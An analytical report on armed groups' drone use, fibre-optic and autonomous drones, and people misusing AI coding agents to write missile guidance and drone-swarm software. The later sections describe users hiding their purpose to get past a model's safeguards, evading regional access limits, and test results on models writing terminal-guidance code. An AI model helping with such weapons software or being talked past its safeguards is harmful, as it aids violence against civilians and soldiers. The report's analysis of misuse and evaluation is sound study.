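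Estimates of where non-state drone attacks happen conflict. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) puts more than 90% of them in the Middle East and North Africa. That is hard to reconcile with the 4,704 drone events that ACLED logged in Myanmar between January 2021 and October 2025, reported in ZMINA's *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific*. The Myanmar total includes the army's drones, but ACLED attributed more than 130 events to resistance groups in January 2024 alone, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*. The 90% figure may come from an older or narrower dataset, like the one Kreps cited, which ended in 2020.

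Counts for Africa also differ widely. ADF Magazine, which US Africa Command publishes, reported nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks across the continent in 2025, almost triple the number in 2024. If that count were complete, most of Lyammouri and Milnes's 245 incidents would have to fall in the first half of 2026. Lyammouri and Milnes more likely found many small attacks that the other analysts missed or left out.

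ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks in Colombia in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded 61 and 333. The ministry has access to army reports that never reach the press, but it is a party to the conflict. According to UNMAS (2026), the United Nations mine-clearance service, the 333 includes only attacks the ministry classed as "effective". Grey Dynamics' *Colombia Drone Warfare* cites a ministry figure of 8,395 attempted attacks. The two figures may cover different periods, but the gap between them suggests that most attempts fail.

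The United Nations' *Attacks with Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS) Carrying Explosive Devices in Colombia* (2026) used open sources to count 121 attacks from January to May 2026, which killed 21 people and wounded 145. About a third of the casualties were civilians. The headline increase of 146% matches the rise from 13 attacks in January to 32 in May, and is not a comparison with 2025. If attacks continued at the average pace of those five months, 2026 would end with about 290, nearly double ACLED's total for 2025 but below the ministry's.

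Sudan's toll is the highest of these. ACLED counted at least 2,670 deaths from drones there in 2025, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). That figure covers both the army and its rival, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, and both receive drones from foreign states or networks linked to those states. The figure is therefore weak evidence about modified civilian aircraft.

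All the event counts depend on someone reporting an attack. They miss attacks in remote areas and failed flights that nobody filmed, and one event can include several strikes.

### How the practice travels

The evidence is strongest for commercial supply, because the aircraft themselves show where they came from. Wreckage and film from nearly every theatre show consumer models or parts made for civilian use. Hezbollah's FPV drones seem to be made locally with 3D printers and ordinary electronics, for an estimated $300 to $400 each, according to an expert close to the group in C4ISRNET's *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (2026). In Myanmar, ACLED attributes part of the resistance's decline in drone strikes to Chinese export controls. An analyst told DW that the controls had slowed purchases without stopping them. In both accounts, the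 fighters depended on Chinese suppliers. Evidence of the chain of sale from a particular shop to a particular group is usually missing.

Iran's drone support for its partners is well documented. Hezbollah and the Houthis both received Iranian drones or designs, and Hamas later got Iranian help with its own programme. ACLED traces the Rapid Support Forces' drones to networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming them. Mali's government accuses Ukraine of supplying the FLA, which Ukraine and the FLA both deny. Nobody has produced public evidence of a delivery.

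An FLA spokesman told AFP's *From Donbas to the desert* (2025) that some of the group's members had trained on FPV drones in Ukraine and then taught others at home. The FLA's own admission carries more weight than its enemy's accusation. Goxho (2026) writes that Ukrainian specialists are training FLA fighters with fibre-optic drones, which the spokesman did not say. Rueben Dass, a researcher writing in the South African publication *ISS Today*, sees African groups imitating tactics from the war in Ukraine but does not claim that they have formal ties with Ukrainian drone engineers.

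Drone skills also spread when people change sides or help other groups. JNIM's drone use increased after a former Malian colonel with extensive knowledge of drones joined it from the Tuareg separatists in 2024, according to ADF Magazine's *Malian Insurgents Attack With Drones* (2026). The timing is consistent with his having helped, though JNIM had begun its drone strikes the year before. Serwat, an ACLED analyst, noticed fighters speaking Kanuri in Islamic State's video of the Niamey attack. Kanuri is more common around Lake Chad, so experienced operators from the group's West African branch may have helped, though this is inferred from the language.

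Colombian cartels are sending recruits to fight in Ukraine to learn to fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, according to Ynet's *Colombian cartels send recruits to Ukraine to master killer drones*, which draws on the Financial Times. The article's evidence includes an account from a Colombian drone operator serving there, who described cartel recruiters looking for people to learn. Nobody has published a count of how many recruits have gone home and used the skill.

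Online videos and chat groups are so common that their influence is hard to isolate. Schori Liang describes operators exchanging printable designs and piloting advice on messaging apps. This shows that the material circulates, but rarely that a given group learned a given method from it. The same videos also serve as propaganda and as proof for donors. Hezbollah is the closest thing to a test. It had a capable sponsor, yet the analyst Samuel Bendett told C4ISRNET that its people were "learning themselves" when it came to FPVs.

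Captured equipment has played the smallest documented role. Hamas reverse-engineered Israeli drones that crashed or that it shot down, according to Paterson and Khalil. In April 2026 the FLA briefly held an intact ground station for Mali's Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 drones, but there are no reports that it used the station to fly any.

### Fibre-optic drones and the speed of diffusion

An enemy can jam the radio link of an ordinary FPV drone. A fibre-optic drone instead trails a cable, thinner than a fishing line, back to the pilot, so jammers have no radio signal to disrupt. The cable adds weight and makes the drone slower and easier to shoot down.

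Both armies first looked to AI to overcome jamming, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025). Russian engineers turned to fiber-optic cable because software that steers a drone to its target was often less reliable than a capable pilot and needed more expensive hardware. For an armed group, cable also has the advantage of letting the pilot choose the target and requiring no new code.

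Accounts differ on when Russia first used fiber-optic drones in combat. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024), citing Russian sources, dates the first use to 13 August 2024 in the Kursk region. CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* puts the first use in Ukraine in spring 2024. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, agrees with the Kyiv Independent that use at scale began in Kursk in August 2024, so that month is the best starting point for measuring how fast the weapon spread.

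| Group | Date | Months after August 2024 | Evidence that the drone had a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kachin rebels, Myanmar | May 2025 | 9 | Inference from a later monograph |
| FLA, Mali | June 2025 | 10 | Two researchers' account of an attack |
| FLA, Mali | July 2025 | 11 | The group's own pictures |
| Colombian guerrillas | February 2026 | 18 | Military investigators |
| Hezbollah, Lebanon | March 2026 | 19 | Attack video, then cable on the ground |

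Narang writes that Myanmar's resistance used fibre-optic drones against army helicopters in 2025. The best match is the 20 May attack, in which Kachin rebels hit a helicopter, but TWZ's *Mi-17 Appears To Have Been Downed By FPV Drone In Myanmar* describes the weapon as an FPV drone without saying it was fibre-optic.

The FLA has a stronger claim to fibre-optic drones, but sources disagree about when, or even whether, it has used them in combat. AFP reported that the FLA had released pictures of one in July 2025, and Allen and Lyammouri, in *How Fiber-Optic Drone Warfare Spread from Ukraine to Africa's Conflicts*, date an attack with one to 22 June. But a year later Lyammouri and Milnes dated the capability from July. They also said that an April 2026 attack that got past jamming may or may not have used fibre-optic drones. ADF Magazine credited the FLA in April 2026 with adopting the technology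 the year before, but a month later the magazine's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026) called it untried in the Sahel. Some of the confusion may arise because a group can own and film a weapon before fighting with it.

A non-state group was therefore first confirmed to have fibre-optic drones about eleven months after their mass use began, or ten if the report of the June attack is right. The first firmly documented combat use by such a group came after 18 or 19 months. Colombian investigators called a guerrilla attack on a barracks in February 2026 the country's first documented fibre-optic strike, according to Grey Dynamics. Hezbollah released its first video of such an attack in late March, and an Israeli volunteer ambulance driver later found coils of cable around a drone that had crashed in his backyard, according to Newswav's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine*. Sutea also mentions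 reports of the drones among Sudanese militias and Mexican cartels, but gives no dates.

Ukraine was not much faster than the rebels to adopt fibre-optic drones. In March 2025, seven months after Kursk, a prominent Ukrainian commander estimated that about one in ten of the country's drone units was using them effectively. Ukrainian industry caught up around the middle of the year, and the army approved more than 80 designs within months. The FLA showed its drone on film at about the same time, but it had only one, while Ukraine had production lines. Hezbollah's own newspaper said the group had spent the 15 months after the November 2024 ceasefire converting attack drones to fibre-optic links. By mid-2026, most of its recent FPV strikes used them.

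Later groups can catch up faster. Lyammouri and Milnes found that, in the Sahel, the delay between one group's use of a capability and the next group's had shrunk to as little as two months.

### Whether drones help weak actors for long

Drones have contributed to several recent successes by weaker forces. Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones on 7 October 2023, some of which knocked out Israeli surveillance equipment and delayed the response. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist movement that overthrew Syria's government in December 2024, had its own drone factories. In April 2026 the FLA and JNIM took Kidal, a town in northern Mali, after drone attacks on other government positions, according to ADF Magazine's *Africa Corps Adds Drones in Mali* (2026). Between the April 2026 ceasefire and mid-June, FPV drones caused most of the Israeli army's deaths in Lebanon. Schori Liang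 concludes that cheap drones have shifted the balance towards the weaker side, since a $500 aircraft can destroy a tank.

All four successes except Hezbollah's involved large ground forces, so the drones' contribution is hard to judge. The Institute for the Study of War's analysts doubt that Hezbollah's drones had a serious operational or strategic effect. The attacks forced many Israeli units to move at night, and Hezbollah then fielded drones with thermal cameras, but the casualties did not bring about the Israeli withdrawal it wanted. Hezbollah's pilots still worked in small scattered cells, and a commander had to approve each target after a separate reconnaissance flight, which made moving targets hard to hit.

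Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones holds back the Sahelian groups more than a shortage of ability. In March 2026 the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against the army camp at Gao airport. Eighteen pilots flew the aircraft, so the drones were not coordinating among themselves, although press reports called the attack a swarm. By adapting Ukrainian training data to Sahelian conditions, the two researchers roughly estimate that preparing the attack took about 8,600 hours of training and 180 practice drones. Satellite pictures the next day showed no major damage. Six weeks later, the footage that the FLA released of its assault on Kidal showed only four drone strikes.

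Analysts disagree about whether pilots are a bottleneck. Those at the Institute for the Study of War say they are not, because a Ukrainian operator needs only three to five weeks of training. Lyammouri and Milnes count the months or years that go into a successful attack. The two views differ largely because they measure different things. One person can learn to fly quickly, but building an organisation that can attack in numbers takes much longer. JNIM flies the most missions in the region but has shown nothing new in over a year. It increasingly prefers drones that drop a bomb and return, which saves aircraft.

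Countermeasures have made the clearest difference in Myanmar. The army carried out only five or six drone strike events in January 2024 but nearly 50 in February 2025, by which time it had overtaken the resistance. ACLED attributes the reversal partly to the army's new jammers. The army had also copied its opponents' drone tactics. "We were very weak in technology and suffered much," an officer told AFP (*Myanmar military adopts anti-junta fighters' drone tactics*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Russian forces in Mali likewise adopted FPV drones after losing ground to rebels who used them. Governments are usually richer than the groups they fight, so once they copy a cheap weapon they can often make more of it.

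Sahelian armies have barely begun to respond to rebel drones, and Lyammouri and Milnes found an attempt to stop them in only ten of their 245 cases. The rebels have kept their advantage mostly because the armies have seldom contested it. Rebel operators are also becoming more skilled, as the share of attacks by operators with only basic skills fell from about 71% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

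## Autonomous targeting on the battlefield and among armed groups

Human pilots chose the targets in almost all the drone attacks that armed groups have carried out in recent wars. Public reports describe three occasions on which drones may have chosen their own targets and killed people: in Libya in 2020, near Bakhmut, Ukraine, in 2024, and in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. The evidence for these cases ranges from two sentences in a 548-page document to wreckage that investigators took apart.

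### Libya, 2020

The Libyan claim comes from the United Nations (2021) panel of experts monitoring the country's arms embargo. In March 2020, forces allied to the UN-recognised Government of National Accord broke out of Tripoli with Turkish support and drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that uncrewed aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down the retreating troops and their supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish four-rotor drone that dives onto its target and explodes. According to the panel, the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

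If that is right, people decided to send the drones after a retreating force, and the drones selected which vehicles or men to hit. But the panel's use of "or" leaves open which weapon hit what, and a drone that can work without a link to an operator may still have had one. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal commentary from West Point, notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone.

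Some of the coverage went further than the panel's text. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the ICRC's website, reprints a mostly careful article from The Verge in which James Vincent wrote that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties". In the panel's text, those words come straight after a mention of the Pantsir, an air-defence system that Haftar's side was using, and most naturally describe losses of Pantsirs.

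The panel's sourcing is also thin. One footnote covers its whole account of how the fighting changed, citing confidential military sources, UN reporting, two published papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. A reader cannot tell which of these supports the sentence about autonomy.

Turkey denied the claim. İsmail Demir, then the head of its defence procurement agency, said there was a clear procedure for giving the final order to strike, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. The EurAsian Times reported that the chief executive of STM, the state-owned company that makes the Kargu-2, insisted on "a manual operator pressing a button". Yet STM's publicity had described the drone as using machine learning to act against vehicles and people. The denials and the publicity could both be true, since the drone could have an autonomous mode that nobody used in Libya,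 but the denials come from the parties with the most to lose if the claim is true.

Outside experts disagreed about how strongly the passage points to autonomous use. Zachary Kallenborn, one of the first two writers to report it, told Vincent that the panel "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the drone could work that way but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute any casualty to one weapon. The question may never be settled because, as Kallenborn noted, a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

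Even if confirmed, the Libyan case would not have been the first use of an autonomous weapon. Vincent describes the Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s that can circle an area for up to nine hours and dive onto any air-defence radar it detects. The new element in Libya would have been software that recognised targets from camera images and attacked troops. The test that the chair of the Geneva talks recorded in 2026 is based on what a system can do, so the Kargu-2 would probably count as autonomous whether or not anyone had used its autonomous mode.

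### Bakhmut, 2024

The account of the Bakhmut test comes from one man with a product to sell, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, in an interview New Scientist published on 10 June 2026. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who now works with a drone start-up. Kokhanovskyy said that in 2024 the company's drones flew to the front in what it called "Terminator mode" and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters took part and two soldiers died.

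People chose the area, the moment of launch and the switch to autonomous mode. Inside the area, the software searched for targets and attacked them, and nobody could see what it was looking at or call it off. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." If the account is true, this is the clearest of the three cases, because the operators did not name a truck, a building or a unit. They would have assumed that anyone in the area was an enemy soldier.

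The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes confirmation as unlikely, because Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. Accounts differ slightly on the location, placing the test near either Bakhmut or Chasiv Yar, a town just to the west. The uncertainty about the death toll matters more. The drones sent back no video, so somebody must have counted the bodies by other means, perhaps from a reconnaissance aircraft. Two deaths from ten drones could also mean two hits or only one, so the test gives little idea of how well the weapon worked. Kokhanovskyy said the company had not repeated the test.

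The story became easier to believe in July 2026, when Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost the post of defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests, and they don't confirm what happened two years earlier, but they show that Ukrainian practice can differ from the official position.

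### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported the attack seven weeks later in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (reprinted as Kramer, 2026).

Ukrainian experts and officers told Kramer that Russian forces had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station. Once there, it was to choose its exact point of impact, most likely the propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise.

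The physical evidence, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes in detail, is better than in the other two cases. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators found small commercial computers made by the American chip company Nvidia inside them. The files on the computer in the drone that struck the city were not encrypted, so the investigators could examine its code, which they said showed the kinds of object it had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that two other recovered drones contained its product. The company does not sell the product in Russia, but resellers offer it widely.

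Almost all of this comes from the Ukrainian side, and only Ukrainian officials have described what the code showed. The Times photographed the computers in those two other drones, but its article does not show the wreckage of the fatal one, as Meduza noted. Still, the officials had found similar wreckage before 6 July, and they say Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May. A real test seems much more likely than an elaborate fake. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, called the computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

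It is harder to say whether the drone was an autonomous weapon than whether it had AI on board. A person chose the station, and if the tanks there count as a specific group of targets that a person had selected, the weapon arguably falls outside the definition that the Geneva experts adopted two months later. It falls inside if the operators supplied only a place and a type of object, and the software identified which objects belonged to that type. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) takes the second view in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writing that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, by contrast, described the drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool", though one trained to track specific objects.

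The way the three civilians died also weakens the common description of the case. The drone hit a wall on the way to its target, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates without AI could have done the same. The software did not select the civilians. In Zaporizhzhia, one drone crashed before it arrived and others did not explode, although Kramer writes that self-targeting drones can hunt more precisely than a human pilot.

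### Terminal guidance

Most of the AI now guiding drones in Ukraine is terminal guidance, which leaves the choice of target to the pilot. Meduza writes that the final stage of an attack is the only one in which either army has used machine vision at scale. By January 2026, both armies were fielding drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. Smith examined several systems that could also navigate and keep operating through jamming, but only after a person had chosen the target.

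Public figures on how common autonomous targeting is are old and come mostly from Ukraine. The best known are in Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which estimates that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, or roughly half a percent of the nearly two million drones it bought that year. The share has almost certainly grown since, but neither Ukraine's army nor Russia's publishes a count of the strikes in which software took over from the operator.

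Bondar also estimated that such software raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These widely quoted numbers reflect the experience of Ukrainian units and developers, who have reasons to like the technology. Nobody has published a controlled comparison of similar crews attacking similar targets with and without it. The gain also depends on how often drones succeed without the software. It will look large where jamming cuts the radio link in the last seconds, because the software needs no link. An experienced pilot with a clear signal or a fibre-optic cable would start from a much higher rate and gain less.

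According to an August article in Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with the widespread use of terminal guidance. The rule may instead prohibit letting software choose the target, and the article may have summarized it imprecisely.

Going from terminal guidance to autonomy may need no new hardware, but choosing targets well is much harder for software than holding one that has already been chosen. The software must search an area by itself and decide which of the things it sees to attack, without a person to rule out burnt-out wrecks, decoys and ambulances.

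### Autonomous weapons and armed groups

No public report has confirmed that an insurgent movement, cartel or terrorist group has used or possesses a working autonomous drone. What is known about the most capable groups suggests that people choose the targets. Hezbollah's commanders approved each target before a pilot attacked it. Pilots also flew the drones that the FLA, Mali's Tuareg separatists, sent against Gao. The Houthis' long-range drones fly without a pilot, but as far as is publicly known people set their destination before launch, so they are closer to slow cruise missiles than to autonomous weapons. Colombian cartels were sending recruits to Ukraine to learn to fly drones.

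Libya is the closest to an exception. The forces that used the Kargu-2 were fighting for a recognised government, but they were a loose coalition, which the panel called "affiliated forces". The panel also describes human smugglers under UN sanctions appearing openly alongside them during an offensive in April 2020. There is no evidence that the smugglers, or any other militia acting on its own, handled the drones, but Turkey had sent advanced weapons and military advisers to a coalition that included such people. An armed group would get an autonomous weapon faster through a transfer like this from a friendly state than by building one.

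The Bakhmut test shows another route. By Kokhanovskyy's account, a private company without a long history in the arms business had a working autonomous weapon in 2024. The company had advantages that few armed groups share, above all a nearby war in which to test its drones and an army that wanted them. But the tools for writing such software have improved a good deal since then.

The Geneva characterisation requires a weapon to identify and select its target, which excludes simple landmines because they react to a weight or a wire and cannot tell one target from another. Vincent noted that a landmine would count if an autonomous weapon were any machine that targets combatants without human oversight. By that definition, armed groups have used autonomous weapons for generations, since they have long laid mines.

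The lack of confirmed cases is better evidence that autonomous drones haven't been used in some places than in others. Israel recovers drones from southern Lebanon and would have every reason to announce that Hezbollah had used autonomous ones, so its silence is fairly good evidence that Hezbollah hasn't. In the Sahel, armies seldom try to stop drones, and few have people who could take a computer from the wreckage and read its code, as investigators in Zaporizhzhia did. A successful autonomous drone attack there might be recorded as an ordinary one. Small Wars Journal makes a similar point about weapons without a data link, which leave no operator's log or video feed.

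### Why a group might prefer a pilot

Drone pilots are cheap because they can learn the basics within weeks and, if they survive, fly again the next day. An onboard computer costs a few hundred dollars, according to Kramer, and a one-way attack destroys it. Fitting one to an FPV drone like Hezbollah's could roughly double the price of every attack. Hezbollah would also have to test the software and keep it working as its targets changed.

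A pilot can also tell people apart. Autonomy is least risky where everyone ahead is an enemy, as Kokhanovskyy's company assumed near Bakhmut. An insurgent group usually fights among civilians it wants to govern, tax or recruit, and often has its own men or allies nearby. A cartel that wants to kill a particular rival gains nothing from software that can detect a person but not identify him. Someone who wants to kill at random may not care who is hit, but can use older weapons that don't need AI.

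Armed groups from Islamic State to Hezbollah have used footage of their drone attacks as propaganda. The drones near Bakhmut sent no video back, which would make them nearly useless to a group that raises money and recruits by showing its successes. A second drone could film the attack from a distance, but it would need its own pilot and link, which removes part of the advantage of autonomy.

### Jamming and the shortage of pilots

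Jamming is the strongest reason to want autonomy, since software that needs no link to an operator keeps working when the signal is jammed. But fibre-optic cable already solves that problem, and armed groups have been quick to adopt it. As long as it works, they have less reason to invest in autonomy.

Controlling drones by cable doesn't solve the shortage of skilled people. Each drone still needs a pilot, and Kramer writes that pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets. Hezbollah has so few operators in southern Lebanon that losing twenty would hurt it badly. With autonomous drones, a few people could launch dozens at once and leave before the first one arrived. Such drones would appeal most to a group that had aircraft but had lost its pilots.

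Deniability might appeal to some armed groups. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once jamming has cut a drone off from its operator, nobody can verify afterwards what it saw or targeted. A group, or the state behind it, could blame a massacre on a malfunction, or say nothing and leave investigators to guess. Most armed groups want credit for their attacks, so deniability probably matters more to sponsors and criminals than to insurgents.

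Terminal guidance offers many of these benefits at a lower price and with simpler software. It lets a less experienced pilot hit a moving vehicle despite jamming. Armed groups that turn to AI will therefore probably start with terminal guidance, and outsiders may find it hard to tell when a group has moved on to greater autonomy.

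## AI models used to write weapons software

An armed group that wants drones that steer themselves has to write the software itself if it has no sponsor to supply it and no insider to steal it. Until recently, that meant finding engineers who could write guidance software, which must work out where an aircraft is and correct its course many times a second. Few people can write it well. Those who can are able to earn a good living legally, and a group that recruits one has to trust that person with its plans.

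Language models that write code offer a way around the shortage. A chatbot writes code for the user to copy and try. A coding agent can also open the user's files and run programs, so it can write code, test it, read the error messages and try again with little supervision. The user still has to decide what the software should do, supply the hardware and judge whether the result works.

Most of the public evidence that people use these tools for weapons comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes misuse that the company found and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Six cases concern conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Chinese cases and one Russian case involved people who seemed to work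 for the state or its arms industry. The other two, a cell in Yemen and a freelance team in Russia, come closest to re-creation by non-state actors.

### The cell in northern Yemen

The Yemeni cell was working on three weapons. The first was a guided rocket that would home in on its target in the final phase of flight. The second was a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, roughly the distance to Tel Aviv. The third was a missile planned in several versions, including one with a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Anthropic does not say who or what would have chosen the rocket's target, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rocket would have been an autonomous weapon.

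According to Anthropic, the cell used Claude Code "in place of human software engineers" to write the programs that steer and stabilise a missile in flight. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, using one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code.

The cell test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours its members returned to Claude for help finding the cause. Anthropic did not publish the cause. Engines, fins and electronics can all fail, and states with long experience lose test rockets too, so the failure is weak evidence about the quality of the software. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon.

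Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all, partly because its members hid what the software was for. Anthropic then banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and other companies. By then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude. Its members can presumably keep testing designs with it, although they have lost one source of help in writing new code.

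Anthropic acknowledged that its view of the programme was narrow. It could read conversations about software but could not see the workshop, the engines or the people. *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons. CEO* (Shalev, 2026) names the Houthis in its headline but points out that Anthropic never did. The Associated Press wrote only of users in "Houthi-held Yemen". It is reasonable to infer that the users were Houthis, since the movement controls much of north-western Yemen and would be unlikely to tolerate another group's missile programme there, but their location does not prove membership. If the cell did belong to the Houthis, the movement may have wanted to depend less on Iran, which already supplies it with drones or designs.

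Accounts differed over how much the cell achieved. Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) reported that a group had "attempted to use" Claude to build rockets and missiles. The cell clearly did use Claude, but it is unclear whether it produced a weapon that way. Akash Shah went further in *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. He described the case as the first public one of its size in which a non-state group used a commercial coding agent in place of engineers to make ballistic missiles fly farther and more accurately. That may have been the cell's aim, but nobody has published evidence that the missiles' range or accuracy improved.

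### The Russian drone swarm

The Russian team set out to build an autonomous weapon, a swarm of one-way FPV drones that would share information and coordinate among themselves. It called the project "DronDoc" or "Serafim". The drones would have been a real swarm, unlike those that eighteen pilots flew against Gao for the FLA, Mali's Tuareg separatists.

In the team's design, a small language model on board would choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. Other software would recognise targets, steer the drone towards them and give the command to detonate. The possible targets included people, and no human had to approve an attack. A finished version would almost certainly count as an autonomous weapon under the Geneva experts' working characterisation. The design also put a language model on the aircraft, so it doesn't fit neatly into the division between large language models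 that help in the workshop and small vision models that fly.

The project is not known to have reached that stage. Anthropic saw the team run its code in simulation and load some of it onto circuit boards, a common step between simulation and flight, but did not report any flight. The team also trained a vision model on Ukrainian combat footage to distinguish enemy targets from friendly ones, with Russian equipment on the friendly list. Anthropic gave no figure for the model's accuracy. The task is hard because the two armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles.

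Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, but the team got around the restriction. It opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began work on the swarm in mid-May. Anthropic's report covers only activity that the company had stopped by August, so the project lasted at most three and a half months. The company linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance programming. It banned accounts associated with the team and used its findings to improve its safeguards. Its summary mentions no blocked requests, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards stopped any of the work before the ban.

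The team's status is uncertain too. Anthropic judged that they were probably freelancers with ties to a regional university who mixed civilian and military work, and that they were not a Russian state entity. The team claimed to have money from the defence ministry, the National Technology Initiative and the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that funds military research. Anthropic could not verify this. Freelancers have a reason to exaggerate their backing, but if the claim is true, the swarm was closer to state-contracted work than to independent re-creation. *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), from the independent Russian news outlet The Insider, repeated the company's account and its doubt about the money but added no confirmation.

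A Russian espionage group described in the same Anthropic report stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system instead of re-creating one.

### How far outsiders can check

In these cases, Anthropic watched people write the code but never saw a weapon. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had a wrecked drone and could read the code on its computer, but knew little about who had written it or how. Governments, United Nations panels and private investigators have traditionally traced weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, and other people can re-examine wreckage. Only Anthropic holds the conversations from Yemen and Russia, and it has good reason not to publish weapons code.

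Outsiders have criticised the company's reporting before. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group linked to the Chinese government had used Claude to run a spying campaign, with 80% to 90% of the activity carried out without human involvement. CyberScoop found that the company's own diagram of the attack included at least four steps at which a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to do more work. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* noted that the company had not named any of the hacking tools the attackers connected to Claude. These criticisms are a reason for caution about the phrase "in place of human software engineers", which describes a division of labour that only Anthropic could observe.

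Anthropic also has an interest in the debate. Two days after it published the report, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, as Shalev noted. The company favours limits on China's access to advanced chips and warns about the risks of open-weight models, many of which come from Chinese competitors. But the two cases embarrass Anthropic, because they show that customers used its product to work on weapons and that its safeguards let some of the work through. If the company had invented the evidence, it would probably have chosen something more flattering.

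Six weapons cases in about eight months provide little evidence of how common the practice is. They involve only Anthropic customers whom the company caught, and it chose the cases because they were notable. Anthropic also passed on findings to other companies whose services the same people had used. GNET's article treats the appearance of two unrelated teams in different wars as a hint of a wider pattern. This is some evidence, but it is weak because the same observer found both teams.

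### Tests on a simulated drone

On the day it published the misuse report, Anthropic also released tests of how well models can write this kind of software. In the main test in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a model had to write a program that would fly a simulated drone into a vehicle on a road. The simulation marked the vehicle in the first picture from the drone's camera, so the test measured terminal guidance rather than the ability to choose a target.

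Each model had twelve launches per trial. After each launch, it received the kind of information a human engineer would collect from a test flight and could change its program before the next. Anthropic ran five trials in each of nine settings, for a total of 60 launches per setting and 540 per model. The settings varied in how the vehicle moved, how easy it was to see and what stood around the road. In the easiest, a brightly coloured vehicle was parked in an empty field.

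| Model | Parked, easily seen vehicle | Vehicle moving at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

The Chinese company Moonshot makes Kimi K3, and Anthropic makes the other models. Opus 5 hit the vehicle in 48 of 60 launches (80%), and Sonnet 5 in three (5%). Almost all of Kimi K3's hits came against the parked vehicle. Only Opus 5 hit the camouflaged vehicle, in 8% of launches, and no model could reliably hit one that dodged or was parked among decoys.

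These percentages count every launch, including early ones made with a program that did not yet work. A model that missed eight times and then hit four times in a row would score 33%, although its final program might be good. The scores therefore reflect both how quickly a model reached a working program and how good that program was. They are not comparable to the 70% to 80% success rate that Bondar estimated for Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance, which were finished products used against real targets.

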